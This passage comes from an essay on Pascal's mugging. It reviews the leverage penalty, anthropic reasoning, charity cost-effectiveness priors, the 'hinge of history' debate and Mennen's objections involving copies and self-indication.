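One participant tried to avoid that conclusion by arguing that a being that can torture 3↑↑↑3 people and a being that can inflict one torment of that intensity need much the same abilities, so strong evidence against the first should also be strong evidence against the second. But the counting argument lowers only the chance that you are the person such a being approaches, not the chance that it exists. In a small world with one immense torment, the chance that you are that person may be quite high.

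### What the onlookers may believe

Onlookers make no decision, yet they have no better reason than the target to believe the mugger, because hardly anyone even witnesses a genuine offer of that size. Even eight billion television viewers would be a negligible number compared with 3↑↑↑3. The commenter who asked about onlookers imagined some of them trying to interfere and others holding them back, having realised that anyone who interferes acquires leverage and cuts the probability of success by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

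The planet-wide lottery supports the same answer. A friend standing next to the winner sees the same uniform and should have the same doubts about the official. With a million pranksters for every real official, the winner should hand over the identity card only if the prize is worth about a million times as much as the card. The commenter who devised the example concluded that no special penalty applies to the winner's position, and that the improbability comes from the ratio of real officials to pranksters. Another reader added that the argument can be made without mentioning the target, since the mugger is also one person among 3↑↑↑3.

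Suppose that all 3↑↑↑3 beneficiaries receive a notice saying that a stranger is about to decide whether they live. Almost everybody in that world gets the notice, so they have no reason to divide its probability by 3↑↑↑3. They may still doubt it for other reasons, but they can give it far more credence than the stranger can give the offer. They and the stranger follow the same rule but disagree because the notice is common in the story and the offer is rare. The stranger could not resolve the disagreement by talking to a beneficiary, since a hoaxer could easily pretend to be one.

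### The charge that the penalty is ad hoc

Several readers thought the penalty was the wrong kind of solution even where it works. According to one, the reasoning behind it is that we may not change the utility function, so utility must be unbounded, and because unbounded utility makes the sums diverge, we change the probabilities instead. This reader thought the reasoning was backwards. A utility function exists to express preferences, so it makes sense to revise one that expresses them badly. Probabilities should describe the world as accurately as possible, and the fact that a sum diverges is not evidence about the world.

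The best defence is that the penalty does describe the world in one respect, because the counting argument doesn't depend on utility. The bound of 100/N limits what proportion of a finite population can decide the fate of N others. It would hold equally for an agent that cared about nobody or one with a bounded utility function. Someone who heard the prophecy about the alien Overlord would have to divide by the population of Earth even if the appointment were worth nothing.

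The defence is weaker for the full prior of 2^(−K)/N. Yudkowsky agreed that probabilities should correspond to something real, and looked for a reality in which this prior would give the true frequencies. He used the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. Each universe would have an amount of reality that depends on its complexity, divided equally among its causal nodes. Yudkowsky admitted that this picture appealed to him partly because it makes the sums converge.

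One reader objected that nobody can test Tegmark's hypothesis, so it cannot justify any part of an AI's design. Yudkowsky confirmed that he mainly meant the picture to show that the two penalties are consistent, since they cannot contradict each other if a single imaginable reality satisfies both. He said the combination still felt pretty unnatural to him. Consistency is useful, but it gives no reason to think the prior is correct.

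Another critic objected that a suitable correction factor can make any two theories compatible, so the factor needs a justification of its own. This critic thought the penalty's justification was little more than a refusal to deal with such large numbers. A second critic compared the penalty to a patch on faulty software, which might do for a website but not for an AI on which so much depends. This critic argued that if the usual ways of forming beliefs and making decisions give absurd results together, researchers should find out which is wrong and replace it.

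The original counting argument stands up fairly well to the charge that it is ad hoc. Hanson's reasoning produces a specific factor under specific conditions, and it fails where those conditions fail, as with a single intense pleasure. Someone who merely wanted a correction factor would have chosen one that covers every offer, so this gap is some evidence that nobody designed the factor to fit the verdict. The later versions are more open to the charge. They change the unit from people to life-centuries, then to nodes and computation, and each change helps with offers that the previous unit missed. Each change also makes it harder to say why an agent should regard itself as a random member of the population.

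A third reader suspected that Yudkowsky had begun with the conclusion that one should refuse the mugger and then looked for support. The reader asked whether this sort of analysis would reject paying even if paying were right. Someone answered with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea. They argued that people can examine their reasoning only by using other parts of it, and that a strong conviction that a theory has gone wrong is one of the things they have to work with. Yudkowsky added that starting out by rejecting a claim is less dangerous when it has no evidence in its favour than when it has strong support.

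The counting argument also partly answers the charge that the penalty is ad hoc, because it doesn't always lead to refusal. Under the pure leverage penalty, the agent pays once the sky opens. That result made Yudkowsky uneasy, and an argument built only to protect the five dollars would be unlikely to produce it. Still, it is fair to say that he looked for a reason to refuse because he disliked the alternative, and that he had less motive to examine the assumptions about finite populations and random positions than if they had implied that he should pay.

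### Disbelief as a starting assumption

A later online essay accepts much of the charge but still defends extreme disbelief. It starts from the result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, which makes every alternative look bad. A reckless theory recommends risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds if the possible payoff is large enough. A timid theory gives up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

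The essay proposes to keep a reckless theory but choose a prior under which the worst gambles rarely arise. The agent lowers the probability of an action's possible effect in proportion to the effect's size, and gives infinite effects zero probability. The author thinks this response, which philosophers tend to dismiss as dogmatic, deserves more consideration because it blocks the mugger but still allows sensible long shots. For example, the agent can still think it worthwhile to vote in a close election, where one vote may have about a 1/N chance of changing the result for N people.

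The author concedes that the penalty looks like motivated reasoning, since it derives beliefs about the world from a problem about decisions. But the author replies that everybody already does something similar with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by considering every sequence of a hundred tosses equally likely, you would still give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, you must assume beforehand that some sequences are more likely than others. You can't justify that assumption by its past success without arguing in a circle, so you adopt it because you couldn't make sensible decisions otherwise. The author thinks the same reason can support a prior that dismisses muggers.

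The comparison shows that a prior has to come from somewhere, but it doesn't favour this one over others. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, you could also learn from experience if you favoured simple hypotheses in general but made an exception for one bizarre hypothesis of your choice. Usefulness alone gives little reason to prefer Occam's razor to that rule. The author admitted having no good reply.

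The essay concedes other limits. The prior does not rule out every reckless choice, because evidence can raise the probability of a large effect and some long shots remain attractive. The prior also offers no protection when the agent knows the odds for certain.

Giving infinite effects a probability of exactly zero is harder to defend. A commenter imagined waking up in what appears to be the biblical heaven. After millennia there, you would still have to be completely certain that it will end. The author found this very persuasive, and fell back on the view that probabilities describe how a person chooses between gambles and need not measure how strongly they believe anything. On that view, a probability of zero is just a decision to ignore a possibility. The commenter replied that this seemed circular, since an agent can't use probabilities to decide what to do if it derives them from what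 it has already decided. The author answered that only the prior is a free choice, and that evidence governs every later step. But evidence can't raise a prior of zero, so the person in heaven would remain certain that it will end, however long it lasted.

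## The cost in other cases: physics, existential risk and the long-term future

The person in heaven is a fanciful example, but a leverage penalty can also stop an agent from learning ordinary science. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the agent who turned the mugger away works at a physics institute. A few days after the mugger vanishes, a colleague offers an explanation of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion.

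### The physicist and dark energy

Her equations are very simple and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. The agent is excited at first. Then it works out that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. None of those people will exist if humanity destroys itself first, so the people now on Earth could decide whether they live. The agent assigns a prior probability of about one in a googolplex to anyone having that much influence, so it tells her that the equations must be wrong.

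She asks whether the equations could be true while her actions make no difference, because their effects on the future cancel out exactly. The agent answers that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so each must have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over the future. A ten-trillionth of a googolplex is 10^(10^100 − 13), still far too many people for the agent to believe that one person could affect.

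This seems to be the penalty's most serious drawback. Refusing a man in an alley loses little, because he is almost certainly lying, but the colleague has promised nothing and has all the evidence a scientist could want. The agent would prefer a rival theory that fitted the data equally well just because it allowed fewer descendants.

Updating on evidence improves the agent's actions more than its beliefs. The agent can pay a mugger without believing him, but that doesn't help the colleague, who wants to know whether her equations are true.

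A less drastic option is for the agent to accept the equations but conclude that nobody will ever use them. Suppose that, without the penalty, the agent would think the equations, if true, had a 99% chance of leading to N people, where N is a googolplex, and a 1% chance of leading to none whatever anyone does. The penalty divides the weight of the first possibility by N, so the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to N. The agent then believes the equations but is practically certain that humanity will die out or meet some unknown obstacle. More telescope data will not change its mind, because the data would be the same in either case. In its decisions, the googolplex of people counts for about (99/N) × N = 99 lives.

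Even this option depends on what the agent counts. In the picture Yudkowsky used to reconcile the two penalties, each universe divides its reality equally among its causal nodes. If unused dark energy contains as many nodes as the people would, the equations make the agent's position absurdly rare even if nobody uses the energy. The agent would then have to reject the equations or add an exception for which it has no evidence. An exception that takes 1,000 bits to state would reduce the probability far less than a penalty of 3.3 × 10^100 bits.

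### The odds of being an Earthling

The future that known physics allows is much smaller than a googolplex, and Yudkowsky thinks the penalty does no harm there. He takes the galaxies within our reach to contain about 10^80 atoms, and uses the same figure as a very loose estimate of the centuries of life they could support. About 10^11 humans have lived, for at most a century or so each, and at most ten decisions settle each fate. The prior probability that these humans are responsible for the whole future is therefore about

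10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^−68.

It takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome that, and at a megabit per second the brain receives 226 bits in less than a thousandth of a second.

Yudkowsky's evidence is the sight of an ordinary room. If the future goes well, later beings will live nearly all of the 10^80 centuries, and creatures who find themselves in organic bodies will live only about 10^11 of them. Seeing the room then favours being an Earthling over being someone else by about 10^69 to one. This ratio holds only if later beings hardly ever have such experiences. If one in a billion of their centuries were a faithful re-creation of life on Earth, there would be 10^71 re-created centuries, compared with 10^11 original ones. Yudkowsky adds that random hallucinations don't undermine the argument at this scale, because 10^80 beings are too few for many of them to imagine a human life by chance.

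He applies the same reasoning to people who hope to be special even among Earthlings. Suppose 10,000 people make major contributions to a project that saves the galaxies. A human being's chance of being one of them is one in ten million, an improbability of about 23 bits, compared with about 229 bits for being an Earthling. Anyone who dismisses the role as too grand to be true should therefore also doubt being an Earthling. The arithmetic is right, but the two claims need different kinds of evidence. A donor can see that she has given money to the project, but she has to rely on arguments to conclude that it will save the galaxies.

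Another difficulty is that the ratio of 10^69 compares an Earthling only with other inhabitants of a universe full of life. Someone in a universe where humanity soon dies out would see the same room. If the agent starts out thinking both futures equally likely, and reasons as a random member of the population in each, seeing the room favours early extinction by about 10^69 to one, which is the doomsday argument again. Yudkowsky ended the essay worried about whether his proposal implied "anything crazy on anthropic problems", meaning problems about inferring what the world is like from one's own place in it.

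Counting causal nodes avoids this conclusion. Dead galaxies have roughly as many nodes as inhabited ones, so an Earthling's position is about equally rare in both universes. The self-indication assumption also avoids it, because both universes contain the same number of people who see what the agent sees. But that assumption would also remove the penalty from the mugger's offer, because one person hears the offer whether it is true or false.

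### Simulated ancestors

Looking around the room would provide weaker evidence if future civilisations ran detailed simulations of their ancestors. Yudkowsky considers a case where this experience occurs in 10^20 simulations for every time it occurs in the original world. A person's expected influence would then fall by the same factor, from about 10^69 centuries of life to about 10^49. He says the penalty does not require anyone to believe in such simulations when the stakes are this small.

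In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) uses the possibility that we live in a simulation to argue against the view that effects on the far future are so large that helping people and animals now hardly counts. Most simulations of our period would probably be short, because the computing power for one long simulation can run many short ones. Someone who relieves suffering today does so in every copy of the world detailed enough to contain it, whereas an attempt to shape the next billion years can succeed only in the original, because the simulations end too soon.

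Let N be the amount of conscious life in the far future and E the amount on Earth in the near term. Let F be the fraction of the far future's conscious life that consists of detailed simulations of planets at our stage. T measures how much more intense and controllable future experiences are, and D is a discount for the difficulty of steering a distant future. Working for the far future is then better than helping now by a factor of

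T × D / (E/N + F).

If there are no simulations, F is zero and the factor grows in proportion to N. Simulations keep the factor from ever exceeding T × D / F, because a future twice as large contains twice as much to influence but also twice as many simulations in which short-term help counts.

Tomasik tries T = 10^4, D = 10^−3 and F = 10^−6, which makes the far future ten million times more important. Without simulations, the same T and D would make it 10^31 times more important if E/N is 10^−30. His value for F is little more than a guess, and he allows that the true fraction could be nearly 100% or less than 10^−15. But the argument still holds with considerable doubt about simulations. If F has a 1% chance of being 10^−6 and is otherwise zero, short-term help keeps about 1% of its expected value across all the copies, so the factor rises only from 10^7 to about 10^9.

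N drops out of the calculation here much as it does under the leverage penalty, as Tomasik notes. His version has the advantage of starting from a guess about what advanced civilisations do with their computers, so evidence about that could change the result, and reaching it doesn't require rejecting a theory of physics.

### Karnofsky's prior and Yudkowsky's reply

The same questions arose in a more practical dispute about charities, some of which work to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects. In *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a sceptical way to assess large claims, which he also offered as a solution to Pascal's mugging. He starts with a prior for how cost-effective charities are in general, and treats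 an estimate for any one charity as a noisy measurement. An extremely high estimate is then probably wrong unless it has good support.

A simple case shows how strong this adjustment can be. Suppose the true values of charities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates one charity's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Bayes' theorem gives an adjusted value of X/(1 + X²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Once X exceeds 1, a mugger who promises more lowers the adjusted value of his offer.

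Karnofsky's method avoids the mugging mainly because its bell curve makes enormous values almost impossible from the start. One commenter objected that the complexity penalty produces nothing like a bell curve, since laws of physics that allow vast payoffs take hardly more bits to state than laws that do not. Karnofsky's method is sensible for comparing ordinary charities, but as an answer to the mugger it assumes the low probability that needs explaining.

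*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) challenged the method. Karnofsky took its main complaint to be that his prior implies unjustifiably low probabilities for certain events. He answered that his prior concerns the merit of one action relative to others, not the number of lives saved. Suppose action A has a one in ten billion chance of saving 10^30 lives, and action B has an even chance of saving one person. The estimate may exaggerate A's chance, but it may also overlook B's indirect effects, since the person B saves may help others and could even have a tiny chance of affecting the far future. Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment does not defeat existential-risk charity as such, but he thought it defeats a charity that points to the size of the stakes without making a strong case that it can help.

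Yudkowsky replied that the leverage penalty only sets the prior, which evidence can then raise. If an action might affect 10^50 future lives, the penalty requires "just 166 bits" of evidence. A reader found "just" a strange word for so much independent evidence in favour of a novel argument. Yudkowsky conceded the wording but maintained that 166 bits are within reach, while the evidence for an impact of 3↑↑↑3 lives is not. He also objected to doubting the evidence but not the prior, because someone who takes a prior of 10^−50 at face value and then discounts all the evidence on the grounds that experts are overconfident can never learn that the prior was too low.

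About 130 of the 166 bits are needed to establish that a person is one of 10^11 early humans, and ordinary experience may supply those. The other 37 would have to show that the outcome depends on that one person, which few charities claim of a donor. If a million people share the responsibility, about 17 bits are enough instead of 37, though each person's share of the credit is correspondingly smaller. Those 17 bits amount to odds of about 100,000 to one, which is still a lot for an informal argument to provide.

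Yudkowsky doubted that the penalty recommends caution. He said that an agent using the penalty will probably conclude, after a moderate amount of evidence, that it lives in an ancestor simulation. The agent should then try to make the most closely simulated parts of history pleasant for the people in them, perhaps by paying for better meals at decision theory conferences. He did not think Karnofsky would endorse that. He advised people who work on existential risk not to argue from tiny probabilities at all, because they can find projects with a moderate chance of success.

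### The most influential time in history

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill applied a low prior to the present century in an online post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, restates the question in terms of people. He measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He then asks whether we are among the million most influential people ever, in a civilisation that goes on to settle the stars. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and you reason as a random member of the population, the prior probability is

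10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18.

The leverage penalty concerns how much power a person has, while MacAskill's prior concerns their rank in influence. Somebody must be the most influential person in history even if nobody has much influence, but it is unlikely to be you because the population is so large.

MacAskill grants that evidence can overcome a tiny prior, but he finds the claim "fishy". He compares it to dealing a supposedly shuffled pack of cards in perfect order. Every order is equally improbable if somebody shuffled the pack, but a perfect order suggests that nobody did. Similarly, people who seem to be living at the decisive moment should suspect their own reasoning. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in a hundred million, and raising it to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of about ten million. A clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance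 provides a ratio of about three. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide a ratio millions of times higher, and infers that altruists should generally invest their money for later use. At a return of 5% a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, thought its conclusion depended mostly on the choice of prior and that a uniform prior was wrong. If a decisive event such as human extinction, or one group making its values permanent, happens in one century, it can't happen in a later one, so earlier centuries deserve more weight. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000, because humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, apparently without such an event. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so measuring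 history in people instead of centuries raises the chance to about 5%. Ord's preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

MacAskill replied that the rule fails on similar questions. Under it, the first person ever to live would assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions were likely to follow. In a population known to number three, the chances of each in turn being the most influential would add up to only three-quarters, although one of them must be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the population size is radically uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones. In the second case, the missing quarter can be the chance that the event never happens. He also thought MacAskill's prior leads to too strong a conclusion, that there is almost no chance of extinction in the next century.

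Ord's prior suits the question of whether something decisive will happen soon. MacAskill asks a slightly different question, which is whether the present is influential. If a disaster were imminent but people today had no idea how to prevent it, the present would not count as influential by his definition.

Another critic argued that most of the coincidence lies in how early we live. If about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive today, then living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first hundred billion people of a vast civilisation. Anyone who accepts that we are that early has already accepted nearly all of the improbability. Yudkowsky made a similar point about being an Earthling.

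MacAskill agreed that being early calls for a large update, as do our fast economic growth and our confinement to one planet. Such growth cannot last, because after 10,000 years at 2% a year, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times today's economy. He concluded that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But he did not think being early was enough to single out the present, because hunter-gatherers lived even earlier and knew too little to do much for the distant future.

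Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill builds a vast future into the claim that this is a decisive time. People who make that claim usually do so because they think humanity may soon die out. If the number of people still to come, N (in millions), is uncertain, the prior should be the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This alone is more than 10^13 times MacAskill's figure of 10^−18.

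Mogensen's correction is sound, but it would make little difference to an agent with a leverage penalty, because the added probability comes from futures with few people in them. This is less clear if the future is short only because people now fail to prevent a disaster. The size of the population then depends on the decision, as it did when the mugger offered to create new people.

### A pint of beer

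Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugging that needs no magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also develops vaccines, has nearly finished one that would stop the plague but is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion more people to live. The pint is therefore worth 10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life, so he buys the pint.

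The leverage penalty hardly affects this offer. Yudkowsky's bound of 100/N allows a probability of up to 10^−14, ten times Pascal's figure. A strict bound of 1/N would be a tenth of Pascal's figure and would reduce the value of the pint only from ten lives to one.

Pascal could use the idea behind the penalty to check his own figure. He is one of about eight billion people alive before almost all of the ten quadrillion. Let p be the probability that humanity's survival depends on somebody now alive buying a drink. If he is no likelier than anyone else to be that person, the pint is worth p × 10^16 / (8 × 10^9), or 1.25 million × p lives. That is less than a thousandth of a life if p is below about one in a billion. The stranger's story raises his chance of being that person a little, but false stories must greatly outnumber true ones. Ordinary doubt about breweries with secret vaccine laboratories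 protects him, and the penalty adds only the fact that he is one person among billions.

Pascal should also consider giving the £2 to real work on pandemics. If that had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation by the same arithmetic. This fits Yudkowsky's view that better opportunities are available, and it makes the pint a poor purchase. But it also means remote effects on the future should determine how Pascal spends the rest of his money.

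Balfour's mugger goes further and tells Pascal that he now faces the same problem at every moment, because anything he does might affect the future. If he drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he goes to the other, he supports a business whose bright orange packaging might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. Pascal hopes that such possibilities cancel out, but the mugger answers, as Yudkowsky did in 2007, that they are very unlikely to cancel exactly.

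For a rough estimate, suppose that eight billion people each make a hundred choices a day, or about 3 × 10^14 a year in total. Suppose also that the yearly risk of extinction is one in a thousand and that all these choices share responsibility for it equally. Each choice then carries a risk of about 3 × 10^−18, which is an expected loss of about 0.03 of a life when ten quadrillion lives are at stake. The difference in expected loss between two shops is probably much smaller, since Pascal can barely guess which is more dangerous. But it could still outweigh the convenience of the nearer shop, and the leverage penalty gives him no reason to ignore it, because his probabilities are already thousands of times lower than the bound.

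## Copies and counting: the objections of 2017 and 2018

The leverage penalty limits how much one person's choice is likely to affect, so under it each decision counts as a single act with its own small effect on the future, which is how Pascal thinks of his trip to the shops. In December 2017 Alex Mennen argued in an online post that this is the wrong way to count if the world may contain many copies of the person deciding, since all the copies will make the same choice.

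### What a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 would mean

Mennen also doubted that the penalty explains why people refuse the mugger, because he thought nobody really gives the story a probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. He supported this with a hypothetical bet. Suppose the sky has opened, and the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then some other unlikely claim is also true, such as that an outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. Mennen thinks most people would see a chance to profit by betting on that claim with somebody else, if the odds were long enough. An agent with a leverage penalty would apparently see none, because it would still be practically certain that the mugger is lying about the lives, and his other claim applies only if he isn't.

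The bet is not quite decisive, because a man who can open the sky may well know who will win the race, whether or not the claim about the lives is true. The agent could therefore raise its probability for X and still reject the claimed number of lives.

Mennen's other question, what such a low probability could mean in practice, is harder to answer. One can measure a probability by the odds at which someone would bet, but a bet at 3↑↑↑3 to one needs a currency in which 3↑↑↑3 units are worth about 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one unit. Whether anything has value on that scale is part of the dispute. With ordinary stakes, a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 can only mean that you would still treat the claim as false after any evidence you could ever receive. Yudkowsky says he would change his mind if the sky opened, so Mennen could not see what Yudkowsky means by giving the claim that probability now.

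Yudkowsky had defended tiny probabilities on the grounds that all probabilities must add up to 1. Mennen replied that a person can consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) mutually exclusive hypotheses, so each of them could have a probability of at least 10^−(10^26) without pushing the total above 1. He suggested this as a minimum probability for any claim about the world, which would still be high enough for the mugging to work.

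### A mugging among copies

These arguments concern what people believe. Mennen also argued that the penalty is a bad reason for an ideal reasoner to refuse, if that reasoner values every life equally. He relied on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that had the highest expected utility before it observed anything, whatever it goes on to observe.

He asks such an agent to consider this hypothesis. There are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary man approaches one of them and asks for five dollars, but offers no evidence of his powers. If that copy refuses, he kills all the others. None of the others ever meets such a man or imagines meeting one.

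The leverage penalty comes from the coincidence of being the one person the mugger approaches, but a policy involves no such coincidence because it covers every copy, including the one he approaches. If the hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, a policy of paying saves about 3↑↑↑3 × 2^−1000 lives in expectation, far more than five dollars could save elsewhere. Mennen grants that meeting the mugger is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis, since hardly any copy would meet him if it were true. But an updateless agent has already chosen its policy, so the evidence doesn't change what it does.

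### The muggers who are lying

A reader pointed out that Mennen had counted the benefit of paying in one world but not its cost in others. If a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you and a Matrix Lord is possible, then a world with the same number of copies and no Matrix Lord is also possible, and in that world ordinary cheats tell some of the copies the same story. If your policy is to pay, each copy who hears the story loses five dollars, and the number of these copies also grows in proportion to 3↑↑↑3.

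Let N be the number of copies in each world. Let q be the probability of the world with the honest Lord, r the probability of the world with the cheats, and f the fraction of copies in the second world who meet a cheat. Suppose again that five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life. A policy of paying is then worth

q × N − r × f × N/1,000 lives.

N multiplies both terms, so it does not affect which is larger. Paying is better only if q/r is greater than f/1,000. Mennen later set f to 10^−10, which makes the threshold 10^−13. The reader thought Matrix Lords, even if they exist, are unlikely to bother anyone for petty cash. If that makes the honest Lord's world 10^15 times less probable than the cheats' world, the agent should refuse to pay.

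The reader also noticed that the agent may still pay after the sky opens, because hardly any cheat can make that happen. If only one copy in 10^25 meets a cheat who can do it, the threshold falls to 10^−28. The agent therefore behaves much as it would under a leverage penalty, but it never has to assign a probability of 1/N to anything.

Mennen agreed that the reader seemed to be right and promised a follow-up.

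The reader's point differs from Mowshowitz's worry that a policy of paying would attract muggers. A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply objected that nobody would find out about the policy, and that an agent who really cared so much about 3↑↑↑3 lives would put up with any number of false muggers for the sake of one who might be real. The losses to the copies do not depend on anyone finding out, because in a large enough world cheats approach vast numbers of people anyway.

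Mowshowitz suggested a similar idea, that before any mugger appears, people can expect to save at most about one life each, on average, by paying. This seems right within a single finite world, since the number of lives saved cannot exceed the number of people. But it does not show how to compare worlds of different sizes.

### A series that never settles

Mennen's follow-up of 2018 accepts that the world of cheats outweighs the world with the honest Lord. It then asks why the agent should stop there. With N standing for 3↑↑↑3, the agent can go on to consider these worlds:

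| World | Copies of you | Muggers | The world favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | one honest Lord | paying |
| 2 | N | only cheats | refusing |
| 3 | N² | N honest Lords | paying |
| 4 | N² | only cheats | refusing |
| 5 | N³ | N² honest Lords | paying |
| 6 | N³ | only cheats | refusing |

In worlds 1, 3 and 5, each Lord approaches one copy and controls the fates of about N others, and nobody meets a cheat. A policy of paying therefore saves about N × N = N² lives in world 3.

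Replacing N with N² lengthens a world's description by only a few bits. If it adds four bits, world 3 is sixteen times less probable than world 1, but N times as many lives are at stake. World 3 therefore outweighs the first two worlds together, and the agent should pay. World 4 is as large as world 3 and much more probable, so it outweighs world 3 just as world 2 outweighed world 1. The agent should now refuse, but considering world 5 would reverse the decision again.

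Mennen compares this to asking for the value of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … The sum looks like 0 if you group the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, and like 1 if you group them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … The running total alternates between 1 and 0. The mugger's series is worse, because its swings become about N/16 times as large with each increase in the size of the worlds.

Yudkowsky's point that unaffected people cancel out of a comparison does not help here, because a policy shared by all the copies affects more people in a larger world. Mennen adds that the argument for the leverage penalty does not imply that the expected population is finite, and that the population might even be infinite.

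Mennen also rejected the conclusion some readers had drawn from his first post, that people should pay the mugger. In that post he had reached a verdict by considering only a few salient outcomes, and he now thought this was a mistake because the verdict depends on which outcomes are chosen. He blamed this dependence on the assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of people, which he wanted to give up for other reasons as well.

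A defender of the penalty could insist on comparing only worlds of the same size. Refusing is then better for every pair in the table, and if the sky opened, paying might be better for every pair. But the better choice could differ between pairs of different sizes, for example if honest Lords were more common in larger worlds. An agent who values every life equally must then choose according to the larger pair, but there is no largest pair.

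### Self-sampling and self-indication

The same difficulty appears if the agent considers its own act instead of a policy. It must then estimate the probability that the mugger in front of it is honest, and that estimate depends on how the agent reasons about being one observer among many.

The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you regard as relevantly like you. The self-indication assumption instead weights each hypothesis by how many observers would be in your situation if it were true.

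Suppose two worlds are equally likely before you observe anything. One contains a single person, who meets a lying mugger, and the other contains a million people, one of whom meets an honest mugger. You meet a mugger and can't tell whether he is honest. Under self-sampling, you were certain to meet a mugger in the small world and had a one in a million chance of meeting one in the large world, so the odds against his honesty are a million to one, which is the leverage penalty.

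Under the self-indication assumption, the odds stay even because each world contains exactly one person in your situation. You are a million times more likely to live in the world with the larger population, but a million times less likely to be the person the mugger approaches there, so the two factors cancel.

Mennen argues that an agent who values every life equally needs self-indication, and he supports this with a bet. There is an even chance that the world contains one person or two, and everybody in it may bet on which. Suppose that a ticket costs p dollars and pays one dollar if there are two people. If everyone buys a ticket, the expected total gain is

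½ × (−p) + ½ × 2 × (1 − p) = 1 − 1.5p dollars.

Buying is worthwhile at any price up to about 67 cents, which is what the ticket would be worth to someone who gave the two-person world a probability of 2/3. Self-indication gives that probability because the two-person world has twice as many people in the buyer's situation. Self-sampling gives only ½ because everyone has the same experience in either world. Someone who uses self-sampling and considers only their own ticket would refuse to pay 60 cents. If everyone reasons this way, they give up an expected total gain of ten cents.

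The bet does not prove that self-sampling is false. Someone who gives the two-person world a probability of ½ but counts the other person's ticket as a result of the same decision will also pay up to 67 cents. But that buyer is again evaluating a policy, and evaluating the mugger's offer that way brings back the series that does not converge.

Self-indication doesn't settle the mugger's case either. Under this assumption, the probability that the mugger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest muggers, divided by the expected number who meet muggers of any kind. Worlds with N² people and N honest Lords increase the first number, while equally large worlds full of cheats increase the second. Both numbers grow without limit as the agent considers larger worlds, so the fraction has no definite value.

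Self-sampling gives a definite probability, about 1/3↑↑↑3 with a suitable reference class, but the bet suggests that an agent who adds up everyone's gains should not act on it. Mennen's objection is therefore strong against a prior that relies on self-sampling while valuing every life equally. It is weaker against an agent who rejects the policy view and judges each act by its own effects, though that agent must accept the loss in the two-person bet.

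Researchers are still studying how to choose between such rules. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) describes such problems within standard probability theory in order to compare the main competing approaches precisely.

### A finite amount of reality

The series would converge if larger worlds did not automatically count for more. They do not in the picture Yudkowsky used in *Pascal's Muggle* to reconcile his two penalties, where each universe divides a fixed amount of reality among its causal nodes. He calls this reality "magical reality fluid", a deliberately wrong name to remind himself that he is confused about the subject. He thinks quantum mechanics offers the picture some support, because it seems to divide a fixed total among outcomes in a similar way.

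In this picture, a world of N² copies has no more reality than a world of N copies, and slightly less if its description is longer. Suppose that r, the probability of world 2, is 10^15 times as large as q, the probability of world 1, and that f is still 10^−10. The first two worlds then contribute

(10^−15 − 10^−13) × r = −9.9 × 10^−14 × r.

Each later pair contributes a sixteenth as much as the one before, so the series sums to about −1.06 × 10^−13 × r. The agent refuses, and no larger pair of this kind can reverse the decision.

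To keep the total finite, Yudkowsky must also assume either that only universes with finitely many nodes exist, or that an infinite universe has some rule for dividing a finite amount of reality so that every moment of experience gets a definite share. He allowed that an agent's uncertainty might need this structure even if reality lacks it.

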